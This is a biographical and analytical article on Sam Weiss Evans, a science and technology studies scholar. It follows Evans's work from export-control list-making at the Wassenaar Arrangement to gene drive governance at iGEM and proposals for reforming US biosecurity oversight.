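# Sam Weiss Evans: a science and technology studies scholar in biosecurity governance

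## Training and career, from export controls to biosecurity policy

Sam Weiss Evans is a scholar and policy adviser who studies how societies come to treat a piece of research or a technology as a security concern, and how they respond. Evans works in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. After a career mostly in universities, Evans joined the staff of a congressional commission on biotechnology and is now Senior Advisor for Biosecurity and Global Risk at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation in Washington. The name also appears as Samuel Weiss Evans, Samuel A. W. Evans and Sam Evans. Nicholas G. Evans, a bioethicist who writes on related subjects, is a different person.

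Much of this work concerns dual use. In export control, this means goods with both military and civilian uses. Biologists and their regulators use the term more broadly, for research or technology that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Biosafety means preventing accidental harm from biological work, such as a laboratory leak, while biosecurity means preventing the deliberate misuse of biology. Governments often approach these problems through list-based control, in which the rules cover only the pathogens or products named on an official list and not others, however dangerous.

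Evans took a BA in physics and philosophy at St. Olaf College in Minnesota, then a master's degree in management research and a doctorate (DPhil) at Oxford, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Sam Weiss Evans*. The doctoral supervisor was Steve Rayner, whom Evans had first approached seven years earlier as a visiting student looking for a tutorial. Evans had not planned to work on biology. In the thesis acknowledgements, Evans writes that some weeks in the archives of the Harvard Sussex Program, which collects material on chemical and biological weapons, showed that such weapons were the wrong subject.

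### The Wassenaar thesis

Evans instead chose a subject so obscure that officials kept asking why anyone would pick it. *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2009) is a study of how one international body rewrites a list of controlled goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among governments, forty at the time, to keep common lists of conventional weapons and dual-use goods whose export each member should control. It inherited much of its structure from CoCom, the committee through which Western states kept technology from the Communist bloc during the Cold War, but it has no official target. Its stated aim is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and related goods. Other bodies cover most nuclear, chemical, biological and missile items. Members write the agreed lists into their own regulations, and national officials, rather than Wassenaar, decide whether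 to license each export.

Changing the dual-use list takes at least a year. Evans described the steps again in a later report, *Revising export control lists* (2014). A government fills in a thirteen-part form with the current wording, the wording it wants, a technical justification and an explanation of how the item measures up against a set of criteria. The main criterion is whether the item is a major or key element in developing military capabilities. Other criteria include whether countries outside the Arrangement already supply it, whether governments can control its export, and whether another regime covers it. The proposed wording must specify the item clearly and objectively. A government that wants an item off the list usually argues that it no longer meets one of the criteria, for instance because foreign firms now sell it.

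In early March, delegations post their proposals, about sixty in an average year, on a secure network. National experts meet for two weeks in June, poll the members' positions, bargain over wording and numbers through the summer, and meet again in the autumn. The plenary then ratifies the changes they agree on. Some states need almost another year after that to amend their national controls. Any member can block a change, and several have vetoed every change in a given year to make a wider political point. By an unspoken rule, a proposal that has been under consideration for three years must be withdrawn for redrafting.

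The thesis includes a real 2007 proposal on fibre lasers. The list already covered certain efficient infrared lasers with an output above 100 watts. The proposing state wanted to lower the threshold to 5 watts for those with a very narrow bandwidth, because small battery-powered models had recently gone on sale and could be used in portable weapons that dazzle soldiers looking through magnifying sights. The proposal form was titled "Fibre Lasers", but that term appeared nowhere on the list. Evans points out that the list controls parameters such as wavelength, efficiency and power, and that somebody has to choose them.

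The thesis is mainly about how they choose. Evans argues that the definition of a dual-use technology depends as much on the social relations around it as on its tangible properties. Evans sorts negotiators' arguments using three framings from the theory of sociocultural viability, which Rayner had worked on. The hierarchical framing, which dominates the Arrangement, treats dual-use technology as a problem of control. Industry tends towards a competitive framing, in which the problem is how to sell the technology. The egalitarian framing, which Evans found mainly among American academics, centres on open access to knowledge. The framings conflict over anomalies, which are cases that do not fit the categories an oversight system relies on.

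Evans follows three such cases through the Arrangement. Members quickly added quantum cryptography to the list under a deliberately vague definition. Focal plane arrays, the detector chips in thermal cameras, caused far more trouble because they were already in commercial production, and because a device that measures pedestrian traffic in a supermarket has much in common with a night-vision system. Members agreed to exemptions in one part of the list in return for tighter control in another, and lost some trust in each other as they negotiated.

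Regulators largely gave up controlling computer hardware. The CoCom list of 1954 simply named electronic computers "other than office calculating machines". As computers spread, regulators needed a threshold, and after several failures they settled on a measure called composite theoretical performance. They had invented it for this purpose and no manufacturer used it, so firms had to run extra tests to learn whether they needed a licence. Computer performance was also likely to double in the two years or so that a new threshold took to reach national law. Then people learned to link ordinary computers across the world into something as powerful as a supercomputer, which made hardware limits largely meaningless. The Arrangement kept a reduced version of the old entry, covering single purchases of large sets of hardware, and shifted its focus to software.

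Given all this, it is a little surprising that the Arrangement works. In the thesis, Evans attributes this to an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which members agree on individual entries without agreeing on what the lists are ultimately for. A state that loses one round can accept the result because it expects another. Evans doubted that this would be enough once controls covered know-how as well as goods. One American official said in an interview that controlling the transfer of a fish but not fishing lessons was "a fundamental failure". But in the United States, sharing controlled knowledge with a foreign national inside the country already counts as an export. When officials proposed to tighten that rule, universities objected that the change would damage open research. The Commerce Department dropped the proposal and set up an advisory committee in 2006, followed by a more permanent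 one in 2008. Evans saw those committees as a place where academics could at least get a hearing for their framing of the issue.

The thesis is strong on procedure. Evans interviewed British and American officials and members of the Arrangement's secretariat, and made its drafting guidelines public for the first time. The deposited copy contains redactions requested by the British government. The interpretation is easier to dispute. Because the theory supplies the framings in advance, the three cases show that the arguments can be sorted this way, but not whether another scheme would sort them just as well.

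Evans's later work draws more on a simpler point in the thesis than on the framings. Export controls assume that a government can define the items of concern, knows whom to keep them from, and can stop them from moving. Critics had written a good deal about the second and third assumptions, but Evans thought the problem of definition had gone almost unexamined, and applied it to biology in 2014. The Australia Group, which keeps the export control lists for chemical and biological items, covers genetically modified organisms that contain genetic sequences associated with the pathogenicity of listed microbes. A novel organism with no such sequence falls outside the control, and Evans warns that people may find out it causes disease only after it is in circulation. The tetanus bacterium is on one of the Group's lists, but it is found everywhere, so listing it can do little more than draw attention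 to people who trade in it. Evans advised states to use lists where the three assumptions hold and other instruments elsewhere.

### Academic posts

Evans was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard from 2009 to 2011, working in both the Kennedy School's Program on Science, Technology and Society and the engineering school. From 2011 to 2014 Evans was associate director for research at the Center for Science, Technology, Medicine, & Society of the University of California, Berkeley. These dates come from the Harvard STS Program's *Sam Weiss Evans*. Stanford University's *Sam Weiss Evans* gives the same account, but its list of degrees dates the doctorate to 2006, which is probably an error because the thesis is dated 2009.

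Evans's work was by then moving towards biology. Evans helped to run the policy and practices component of Synberc, a synthetic biology research centre funded by the National Science Foundation, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Sam Weiss Evans, DPhil*. Evans also helped to lead the Human Practices Committee of the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM), a yearly student contest in synthetic biology. Megan Palmer and Piers Millett recur as co-authors in Rankless' *Sam Weiss Evans*, a profile built from publication data. Palmer, a bioengineer by training, led Synberc's policy work and later moved to Stanford. Millett worked on the Biological Weapons Convention at the United Nations before taking charge of safety and security at iGEM.

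The next few appointments overlap. Evans was a research assistant professor in the STS program at Tufts University in 2018, though the starting date is not public. According to The Conversation, Evans became a senior research fellow at Harvard's STS Program in 2017 and a lecturer in the engineering school in 2019. Biographies from 2018 to the present one at FAS also list Evans as a research affiliate, possibly unpaid, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Program on Emerging Technology.

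Evans spent the academic year 2018–19 at Cambridge as a visiting fellow of CRASSH, the humanities research centre, and also worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). *Dr Sam Weiss Evans*, a page from the university's Centre for Science and Policy, gives both affiliations, which resolves an apparent conflict between two other pages.

The main purpose of the stay was to finish a book with the working title *Is This a Threat?* According to CSER, the book was to trace how societies over several centuries have come to see science and technology as security concerns, and how each way of seeing them brought its own way of governing them. CRASSH says its two main points are that whether something is a security matter cannot be separated from its context, and that decisions about governing it depend on how the people in charge imagine the relation between security and everything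 else that drives a society. The book does not appear to have been published. Neither the current FAS biography nor one published by North Carolina State University in September 2026 mentions it.

Congress had told the Commerce Department to identify "emerging" technologies for export control, and the department asked for comments. Evans replied with thirteen recommendations, which CSER published as *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce* (2019). Evans calculated that up to four years can pass between American officials identifying a technology and other countries controlling it too. Formal listing therefore makes sense only for the narrow range of technologies that the United States is sure to have, and others are sure to lack, for that long. Evans also wanted new entries to expire unless renewed, and officials to keep track of technologies they had considered and rejected. For example, export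 controls might not suit desktop DNA synthesis, but other parts of government could still use a record of why it had caused concern.

At Harvard, Evans tried to bring such questions into the training of scientists through a redesign of the undergraduate engineering curriculum and Ethics in the Lab, a three-year project funded by Schmidt Futures. The Harvard STS Program (2020) reported in its newsletter that Evans and Christopher Lawrence ran a week-long seminar for the project in January 2020 on the social context of research. Eight researchers attended, most of them graduate students, and the week included a visit to a synthetic biology company in Boston. The trial was small, and the newsletter does not include any measure of whether it changed how anyone worked.

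Evans also co-led the Trust in Science project with Sheila Jasanoff, who founded and directs Harvard's STS Program and is among the best-known scholars in the field. (Stanford's biography lists Evans as "Project Coordinator".) The project was part of the Harvard Data Science Initiative (HDSI), and the STS Program took over leading it in 2020. According to the *HDSI Annual Report 2022–2023*, the project aimed to examine what impedes "trusting relations between the producers and users of scientific information". A philanthropic gift from Bayer, the pharmaceutical and agricultural company, paid for research, workshops and conferences.

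### Advisory roles and the move to Washington

Alongside these posts, Evans advised the Safe Genes programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Evans also sits on the council of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), as EBRC's *Sam Weiss Evans* confirms. The Hertz Foundation says Evans "worked closely with" the Commerce Department's technical advisory committee on emerging technology, which does not necessarily mean Evans was a member.

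Evans moved into government work with the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB). *Biography Caitlin Frazer* (2025), a profile of the commission's executive director, describes the NSCEB as a bipartisan body that Congress created through the defence authorisation act for 2022. As a senior policy advisor, Evans led its work on biosecurity, biosafety, standards and responsible innovation. The biographies give no starting date. The GES Center's *Sam Weiss Evans on Transforming American Biosecurity*, a September 2026 announcement of a talk at North Carolina State University, refers to Evans's efforts over "the last three years" to consolidate federal oversight, which suggests a start in about 2023.

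Evans has since left the commission for FAS and continues to work there on reforming the oversight of biology. CSPO's *Sam Evans*, a profile from a science policy centre at Arizona State University, also lists quantum systems among Evans's interests. The talk in September 2026 was about using ideas from STS to design a new government agency. One of its announced themes, how useful anomalies can be in politics, connects it to the thesis.

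## Treating biosecurity rules as experiments

The Wassenaar negotiators mostly saw anomalies as trouble. In later work Evans treats them as evidence, because a case that fits a rule badly exposes what the people who wrote it took for granted. Much of this work argues that the people who run an oversight system should write down their assumptions about science and threats and try out a rule based on them. Under this method, they then record the cases the rule nearly missed, compare results with others who have tried something else, and revise the rule.

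### Gene drives as anomalies

Each copy of a gene ordinarily has about an even chance of passing to any one of an organism's offspring. A gene drive is a genetic mechanism that raises that chance, so an engineered trait spreads through a sexually reproducing population much faster than it would through normal inheritance. Researchers hope to use gene drives against invasive species and malaria-carrying mosquitoes. But the effects could cross borders and last for generations, and some may be irreversible.

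Evans and Palmer (2017), in *Anomaly handling and the politics of gene drives*, argue that whether American biotechnology rules can handle gene drives depends on who is making the case, with what evidence and in what setting. They take the idea of an anomaly from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who argued that calling something an anomaly draws the boundary of the set it does not fit. The American framework, which dates from 1986, regulates the products of genetic engineering rather than the process. On that basis, someone can argue that a gene drive is just a new process for making a familiar kind of product, and so not an anomaly. But it was unclear whether a gene drive in a rodent would count as an animal drug, or whether the rodent itself would count as a pesticide.

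The paper arranges the possible responses by how far they threaten the existing system. The mildest is to deny that gene drives are an anomaly. Some people have said that they are already widespread in nature, or that wild populations will quickly evolve resistance and make the question moot. People who accept the anomaly can adjust the rules to it, as a National Academies committee did in 2016. It thought the standard environmental assessments unsuitable for gene drives and recommended ecological risk assessment, a method already used for toxic substances. Scientists can also respond by changing the gene drives themselves. Some were working on "daisy drives", which should spread only locally, and "reversal drives", which overwrite a drive already released.

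Other responses leave the anomaly unresolved but keep it manageable. Officials can defer a decision, sometimes for good reasons, or end up managing a model of the problem instead of the problem itself. Steve Rayner, Evans's doctoral supervisor, had described a case in the Chesapeake Bay, where new policies had cut pollution significantly in a model, but measurements of the water showed no clear trend. The most drastic responses are to ban the anomaly or to rebuild the system. In 2016, 157 non-governmental organisations called for a global moratorium on gene drives. The system had been rebuilt once before, in the 1970s, when worries about genetic engineering led to review committees and graded laboratory safety levels.

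All of these can look like technical decisions, but Evans and Palmer argue that they also determine who gets a say. Technical fixes, for instance, often close down debate. Daisy drives might open it up, since a community can more easily decide about a gene drive that stays on its own island.

The scheme is more useful for sorting responses than for establishing why people choose them. One category, diversion, means setting up a decoy activity to draw attention away from a problem. The paper treats a $35 million grant from the Tata Trusts to the University of California, San Diego, as showing early signs of diversion, mainly because the "Society and Ethics" part of the project did not address whether the work was a good idea. An omission from a project description and a website is weak evidence that this part of the project was a decoy.

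### Writing down the assumptions

A regulator could also try to state assumptions before an anomaly exposes them. Evans did this for American policy in *The Construction of New Security Concerns in the Life Sciences* (2017), a paper that the National Academies commissioned. The policy covers "dual use research of concern" (DURC), a small category of biology that somebody could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Yet the government's advisory board on biosecurity had written that virtually all life science research arguably has dual-use potential. The government had mostly concluded from this that regulators need a narrower category. Evans wanted more attention to another possible conclusion, that thinking about security belongs in every part of research.

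The board had published eight principles for communicating such research in 2007, and Evans examines the assumptions behind them: that research leads directly to public benefits, that restrictions on it should be rare exceptions, that experts can settle hard cases by weighing risks against benefits, and that the public is liable to panic or misunderstand. Evans accepts that the DURC category is useful within its limits, but objects that it gives no help outside them and that singling out a few experiments suggests all the others are harmless.

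Evans offers six principles in its place. Among other things, communities rather than individuals should judge how worrying a line of research is, and scientists should learn to think about such questions from the start of their training. These principles are harder to apply than the ones they would supplement. A laboratory with a list at least knows what it has to do, but a principle about communities doesn't specify which community decides or what happens when its members disagree.

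In a conference talk, *This is not your "father's" biosecurity* (Evans 2018), Evans took the exercise further by reversing each assumption. Evans argued that traditional controls rest on the assumptions Evans had already found in export control, and on the ideas that states do most of the innovating and that the newest things are the most dangerous. The talk then considered what governance would look like if knowledge were widely distributed, borders were porous and threats could come from anywhere, including nature. Evans pointed to a few organisations that already worked in roughly this way.

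### The case for experiments

Those organisations became the main examples in *Embrace experimentation in biosecurity governance*, which Evans, Beal and colleagues published in *Science* in April 2020. Its 18 authors, Palmer among them, included staff of the Dutch and Canadian biosecurity offices as well as university researchers and defence analysts. The paper grew out of a workshop Evans organised at Cambridge in July 2019.

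It defines biosecurity governance as the processes that influence behaviour to prevent or deter the misuse of biology. The authors argue that most existing efforts are based on the assumption that we already know what to worry about (the pathogens and toxins on a list) and how to govern it (by controlling access). There is no reason to think that the first assumptions were the best ones. A pandemic caused by a pathogen from a laboratory could show that they were wrong, so the authors want tests that give earlier warning.

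They describe several attempts to govern biosecurity differently. The American DURC policies followed two experiments that identified mutations allowing H5N1 bird flu to spread between mammals. These policies rely on scientists to govern themselves, although scientists may not have the training to recognise security risks. Another policy, in 2017, focused on the properties of the organism that an experiment produces, a real change from naming pathogens in advance. But the government reviews these policies only ad hoc.

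About a decade earlier, the Biological Countermeasures Unit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had begun to build relationships with universities, companies and do-it-yourself biology laboratories. The unit reasoned that pathogens already exist in nature and that people all over the world study them for good purposes, so a collaborative approach would work better than a top-down one. It gathered baseline data on what scientists thought of law enforcement, but it did not treat its approach as a hypothesis or decide at the outset how to measure whether it worked. In the 2018 talk, Evans had also wondered what would be left of the programme if its key members moved on.

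ABSA International, the association for biosafety professionals, had noticed that employers were asking its members to assess security as well as safety, which many did not know how to do. It planned training and a professional credential in response.

The paper recommends framing a new rule as a hypothesis, with its assumptions and measures written down from the start. Organisations should learn to recognise awkward cases quickly and share their failures and near misses. Social scientists can help spot assumptions insiders no longer notice. The authors also ask governments and philanthropies to fund a review of the experiments already under way, with attention to industry and to parts of the world with little or no biosecurity governance. They recognise that publishing a gap in the defences could help an attacker, but think discussing how an oversight process works may be less risky than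 discussing what it fails to cover.

The word "experiment" is a stretch, as Evans and colleagues partly concede. Nobody can let a biosecurity system fail in order to see what happens, and nobody fully controls the conditions. They compare their approach to an engineer's cycle of designing, building and testing, which is reasonable, but such a cycle lacks much of what makes experiments persuasive. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell what caused a change in behaviour. Deliberate misuse of biology is also so rare that a programme can run for years without anyone learning whether it prevents any. Evans and colleagues suggest structured feedback from community laboratories as one measure for the FBI. This would show how well agents get on with biologists, but not whether they deter anyone from misusing biology.

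Another difficulty with recording near misses is that somebody has to regard an event as a miss. In an earlier conference paper, *Making trouble practically absent in synthetic biology*, Evans and Emma Frow ask how an issue becomes a "matter of non-concern" in one country and not in another. In the United States, a do-it-yourself biology campaign set out to distribute synthetic seeds. British officials might have taken this as a chance to consult the public, but the American government thought that unnecessary. In Britain, a journalist bought a fragment of smallpox DNA by mail order. Americans would probably have called that a failure of preparedness, but the British authorities quickly decided that their existing arrangements were adequate.

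Neither reaction is obviously wrong, but a register of near misses in either country might well have left out that country's own case. The comparison also helps with a problem that Rappert (2015) raises in *Sensing Absence* about all research of this kind. To say that a concern is missing, a scholar needs some view of how much concern there should be, and critics can always ask where that view came from. Evans and Frow can at least point to another government's reaction.

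### The iGEM gene drive rule

The best-documented trial of the method took place at iGEM, the student competition. In 2010, when 128 teams took part, iGEM had no systematic way to check which genetic sequences they were using. After several near misses, it introduced screening, hired Millett, and began to revise its rules every year. By 2020 it had around 6,000 participants from more than 40 countries. It had also found that checking sequences against known pathogens raised false alarms and missed worrying work, so it moved towards screening sequences by what they do.

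*iGEM and Gene Drives* (2022), by Millett, Alexanian and colleagues including Palmer and Evans, is an insider account of one rule. iGEM's Safety and Security Committee had discussed gene drives in September 2015 and assumed it had several years to write a policy. Then researchers published a proof of principle in yeast, and within 11 months a University of Minnesota team presented its own gene drive project.

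The students also worked in yeast. Their drive was meant to turn the yeast red by removing a gene called ADE2. The antibiotic tetracycline would switch on a second "recovery drive", meant to put the gene back and restore the original colour. They got some of the components to work but never had a functioning drive. They had thought about environmental hazards and ethics, and had not expected the scrutiny they received.

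iGEM only realised what they were doing when they arrived to present it. The team had filled in the general safety form, but the outside specialist who reviewed it did not flag the project. The university's biosafety office had no reporting requirement for gene drives and did not know about the work. The students used no pathogens, export-controlled items or invasive species, so nothing in iGEM's own screening picked them out. Leading gene drive researchers told the press that the project was not dangerous. iGEM still counts it as a near miss, and reasonably so, because the next team to slip through might have had a working drive.

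The committee drafted a policy at the final event in October 2016, according to the case study, and released it in February 2017. In *Science, technology, security* (Evans, Leese and Rychnovská, 2020), however, Evans recalls writing the first draft with Millett after the competition, between their talks at a Cambridge conference on catastrophic risk. Evans calls it the first such policy in the world, though the *Science* paper describes iGEM only as one of the first to have one.

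iGEM teams may not work on gene drives without a special exception, which Millett and colleagues call a "no, but" policy. To get an exception, a team has to persuade the committee that the work is safe, rule out any environmental release and follow published laboratory safeguards. It also has to discuss its plans with a scientist who has worked on gene drives and a current or former regulator. Teams must declare such work themselves, and iGEM can disqualify those that do not. As a check, reviewers read the safety form that every team submits twice a season and the website where it documents its project.

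The definition of a gene drive caused the trouble. iGEM wanted to define gene drives by what they do, so that new techniques would not make the rule obsolete, but the 2017 wording is largely about components. It covers integrating Cas9 (a DNA-cutting enzyme used in genome editing) or a similar enzyme into the genome of an organism that reproduces sexually, "and/or the use of a drive to impact the progeny". Three teams declared gene drive projects in 2017 and three more in 2018, but the committee decided that none qualified. Some teams were inserting the enzyme at random places in the genome, whereas a drive has to sit at the site its enzyme cuts. Others were working with somatic cells, which pass nothing on to offspring.

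The case study describes these declarations as incorrect and attributes them to the limits of a definition based on function. The 2017 wording supports a different explanation, which is that the definition was not based enough on function. A student who was inserting Cas9 at random into an animal's genome and read the rule literally had good reason to declare it.

The 2019 version is better on this point. It opens with the purpose of a gene drive, which is to bias how often offspring inherit a genetic marker. It requires the enzyme to be at a specific site, and excludes both random insertion and cell lines that cannot reproduce sexually. The committee finished it in November 2018 and immediately posted it on the 2018 website, because teams were already planning their next projects. Later, while writing the case study, the authors noticed that readers might take the list of enzymes as complete,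 so they changed the definition again to say that the list was not complete.

No team declared a gene drive project under the new definition, and iGEM knows of no gene drive research in the competition after 2016. This is hard to interpret. The authors allow that the policy may have put teams off, since it sends a discouraging signal and adds paperwork that other projects avoid. A safety officer might consider that a success, but Evans and Millett had also wanted iGEM to keep encouraging students' excitement about the field, and deterring teams could be a failure by that standard.

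It could also mean very little. Only one team had tried to build a drive before the rule existed, so a run of years with none is not much of a change. Some teams every year do not know the rules or fail to follow them, and an undeclared project might have escaped notice, although iGEM had more ways to catch one by then. The case study reports no prediction from 2017 of how many applications to expect, though the *Science* paper recommends writing down predictions of this sort. Interviews with teams that considered a gene drive and dropped it would help distinguish these explanations. No project has gone ahead under an exception, so the most demanding part of the policy remains largely untested.

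The evidence is stronger on why the original review failed. A system that looks for dangerous organisms will miss a dangerous function in a harmless one, even if every reviewer does the job properly. The 2015 discussion did not prevent the surprise, but it meant that the committee already knew the issues and whom to call. The authors also warn that expert consultation will not scale, because few people have built gene drives, and that training more people to build them could make risky work more likely.

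They offer these lessons to the United States government while noting that a competition differs from a country. iGEM can rewrite its rules every year and disqualify anyone who ignores them, and its mistakes have so far done little harm. A national regulator would have to consult, legislate and defend itself in court, and could not count on revising its rules every year.

### Working inside security institutions

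Evans could help write the gene drive rule because of long involvement with iGEM, first as a judge in 2012 and then on two of its committees. Many STS scholars would be wary of getting so close to an organisation they study. In their paper, Evans, Matthias Leese and Dagmar Rychnovská discuss whether such wariness is justified, and each describes a different way of engaging with people who work on security.

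Rychnovská and co-authors worked from the outside, criticising the Czech habit of describing disinformation as a war with Russia in an academic article and a newspaper commentary. A major newspaper rejected the commentary, and when a smaller outlet published it, critics called its authors "useful idiots". Leese had meant to keep a distance while observing police in Germany and Switzerland try out software that predicts crime. But the police began asking for advice, and one formal presentation turned into a three-hour conversation about ethics and social consequences. Evans had a formal role and helped make the rules.

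The main danger is co-option. A scholar's presence can lend legitimacy to a programme the scholar would oppose, and long contact with security officials makes it easy to adopt their view of what counts as a threat. The paper gives the example of peace researchers who advised on international interventions and found that their knowledge of a conflict had helped reinforce existing power structures. Some scholars conclude that nobody should collaborate with security institutions.

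Evans had similar doubts about iGEM. Millett became the only committee chair with the title of vice president, and the safety forms became headquarters' main way of keeping track of teams. Evans had joined the Human Practices Committee, which deals with the wider social side of projects, so that security would not be students' only reason to look beyond the laboratory. People argued heatedly over what iGEM's values should be. At such moments Evans wondered whether staying did more to entrench the supposed separation between science and society than to question it.

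Evans and colleagues reply that no research is impartial, so keeping a distance does not make a scholar neutral. They think getting involved with security institutions is less risky than leaving it to others, because these institutions help decide who and what a society permits. They recommend that scholars be open about their aims and create occasions for practitioners and critics to talk. At iGEM, Evans advised sympathetic insiders and continued to discuss the work critically with other STS scholars.

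This is a good argument against refusing to collaborate on principle, but it is less help to a scholar who is already collaborating and wants to know whether co-option has happened. Evans says the worries about iGEM eased because the committees had good relations and headquarters remained open to their ideas, but a co-opted scholar might say much the same. The authors also choose to judge collaboration by reflection and shared responsibility rather than by changes in policy or behaviour. That fits poorly with the *Science* paper of five months earlier, which recommended that biosecurity programmes set measures in advance.

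The published evidence on iGEM has a related weakness, since it comes largely from people who helped run the programme. The gene drive case study had six authors, two of whom worked for the iGEM Foundation, and Evans and Palmer had both served on the committee whose policy they assessed.

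## Proposals to reform United States biosecurity oversight

Evans then worked at the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology from 2023 to 2025 and helped draft its recommendation on oversight, according to Evans's letter in *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety* in Issues in Science and Technology. The commission was an independent body in the legislative branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025).

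### The commission's recommendation

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) is mostly about competition with China. Its main recommendation is that the government spend at least $15 billion over five years to draw private capital into American biotechnology. It covers oversight in a few pages at the end of a chapter called "Out-Innovate Our Strategic Competitors".

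Those pages contain many arguments that Evans had been making for years. The commission complains that the government relies on two blunt tools, moratoria and lists of hazards. Lists work best when people already know how worried to be about an organism. The government does not routinely evaluate either tool, so it cannot tell how much they improve safety or hinder innovation. Several agencies inspect the same laboratories, asking the same questions on different schedules, and many of them regard biosecurity as peripheral to their main work. The government took 13 years to update its guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders and 10 to modernise its policy on dual use research of concern.

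The formal recommendation, 4.4a, is only that Congress should direct the executive branch to advance "safe, secure, and responsible" biotechnology. The commission describes a new government entity as "one solution" and considers the Department of Commerce the logical place for it. Commerce promotes innovation, has some security responsibilities, and contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which works on measurement and standards.

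The entity would look for new risks and for weaknesses in existing oversight, fund safety research, spread good practice and work with other countries. It would gradually take over existing policies, starting with gene synthesis screening and the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls access to listed pathogens and toxins. It would also license high-containment laboratories. Scientists could report problems to it without being blamed, and it could test new methods with the people affected in a controlled setting called a "sandbox". It might also fund methods for biosafety officers dealing with research projects that "do not fit neatly into existing policies", which Evans's academic papers call anomalies.

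### Seven requirements for a new system

In June 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published *Transforming American Biosecurity*, a briefing paper that lists Evans as its contact but has no named author. FAS says the commission unanimously recommended a consolidated body. This is firmer than the commission's own wording, which calls such a body "one solution".

FAS blames the present system on a "whoops then fix" (WTF) cycle, in which the government waits for something to go wrong, adopts the most readily available solution and gives the job to whichever agency is most convenient. Hardly anyone checks whether the solution worked. Repeating this cycle has left dozens of agencies with some responsibility for biosecurity and the White House with no single agency to turn to.

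The deeper problem, according to FAS, is the streetlight effect, or looking for answers where it is easiest to look. Each part of the system recognises only the concerns its own tools can deal with. FAS gives four examples:

- The National Institutes of Health (NIH) attaches its biosafety guidelines to federal funding, so they miss privately funded research and biotechnology outside health.
- The Federal Select Agent Program covers a short list of deadly pathogens. Scientists who use none of them may conclude that they don't have to think about security.
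- The Bureau of Industry and Security works through export controls, and therefore overlooks concerns that export controls cannot address.
- American implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention focuses on states and on the intention to make weapons, which leaves out civilian dual-use research.

The last example is overstated. A former FBI agent points out in Issues in Science and Technology that Congress implemented the convention partly through a criminal law that applies to anyone who weaponises biology or holds very hazardous material without a peaceful purpose. But that law depends on the person's purpose, so FAS is right that it offers little help with well-meant research that somebody else could misuse.

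FAS sets out seven requirements for a better system, grouped into four stages. Gene synthesis shows what they would involve. Companies make DNA to order from a sequence file sent by the customer. Screening means checking the order for dangerous sequences and confirming that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.

The "assess the concern" stage has three requirements. Officials should identify a concern before choosing a tool, and independently of the tools they have. The assessment should be risk-based and involve people from several sectors, with no sector having undue influence. Oversight should cover research from its early stages through to use, whoever funds it. For gene synthesis, officials would begin with all the ways of getting from a digital design to a physical organism. FAS considers sequence screening only a small part of that.

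Under "innovate the solution", FAS wants an institution with the power and staff to create new governing instruments as well as coordinate existing ones. FAS gives the example of a no-fault system for reporting suspicious DNA orders.

"Test before deployment" also has a single requirement, that new instruments be testable before they apply to everyone. Participants would need legal protection, and officials would need to measure results. Screening is well suited to such tests because a pilot could involve sending disguised orders for dangerous sequences to volunteer companies and counting how many they caught.

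In the final stage, "deploy and iterate", the institution must see solutions through to implementation, with a clear lead across government, and update oversight regularly, as software is updated. One body would then have been accountable for the 13-year wait for new screening guidance, and would have had to keep revising the guidance afterwards.

FAS says that with an agency built on these requirements, screening would have taken 18 months to roll out instead of two decades, because senior officials could have given the job to a single body. The paper contains no timetable and no example of an agency that did something similar at that speed. A single agency would presumably have spent less time on coordination, but the guidance was also voluntary, and an agency without legal power over private companies could not have made them follow it. The requirements to consult several sectors and run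 a trial before deployment are sensible, but they are hard to fit into 18 months.

### The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act

FAS leaves open where the new body should be housed and what law should create it. The closest bill in Congress is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (BMIA), which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced on 29 January 2026.

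Most of the bill is about gene synthesis. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require companies to screen orders and customers. The rules would also cover makers of benchtop machines that print DNA. Companies would contribute to a system for spotting "split orders", in which a buyer divides a dangerous sequence among several suppliers. Auditors would test companies at random with adversarial orders, and violations could cost an organisation up to $750,000. The department would have to review the rules at least every two years.

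The bill still relies on list-based control, since companies would screen against an official list of sequences of concern. It tries to reduce the usual problems with lists by allowing rapid provisional additions and asking NIST to research models that predict what a sequence does. NIST would also set up a sandbox for testing ways of governing biotechnology.

Section 6 would give the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 90 days to assess federal oversight of biosafety and biosecurity and write a plan to improve it. The assessment would have to list every relevant authority and programme, and judge whether agencies use them effectively and where they overlap or leave gaps. The office would also have to consult industry and universities, and work out how to consolidate the rules. Within another 90 days, it would report to Congress on what new powers the government needs and whether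 consolidation requires a new entity. It would also have to start carrying out the parts of the plan that need no new law.

The bill requires the White House to consider promising results from the sandbox when it carries out the plan, but gives NIST a year to set the sandbox up. Officials could therefore start reorganising the system about six months before they had anywhere to test the changes. FAS recommends setting up the sandbox first.

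In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) backed the bill mainly because of the assessment. They argue that half a century of patching problems has produced a culture of "compliance, not curiosity". After the anthrax attacks of the early 2000s and several controversial experiments, the government tightened its rules but rarely evaluated them, and some would not have prevented the incidents that led to them. They admit that 90 days is ambitious, and want outside groups to prepare options before the bill passes so that the administration has a plan ready to use. The FAS paper, published four months later, appears to be an attempt to provide such a plan.

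At an Arizona State University event in Washington, Evans said "I'm rooting for this bill" but called DNA screening a "fleck of pepper" on a tiny slice of a growing pizza, according to CSPO's *Advisor*. More than nine agencies are involved in gene synthesis alone. Evans thought wider reform needed a worked-out vision, more political will, a way to make change require less political capital, and low transition costs. A White House plan could help with the last two, since Congress would know roughly what it was voting for.

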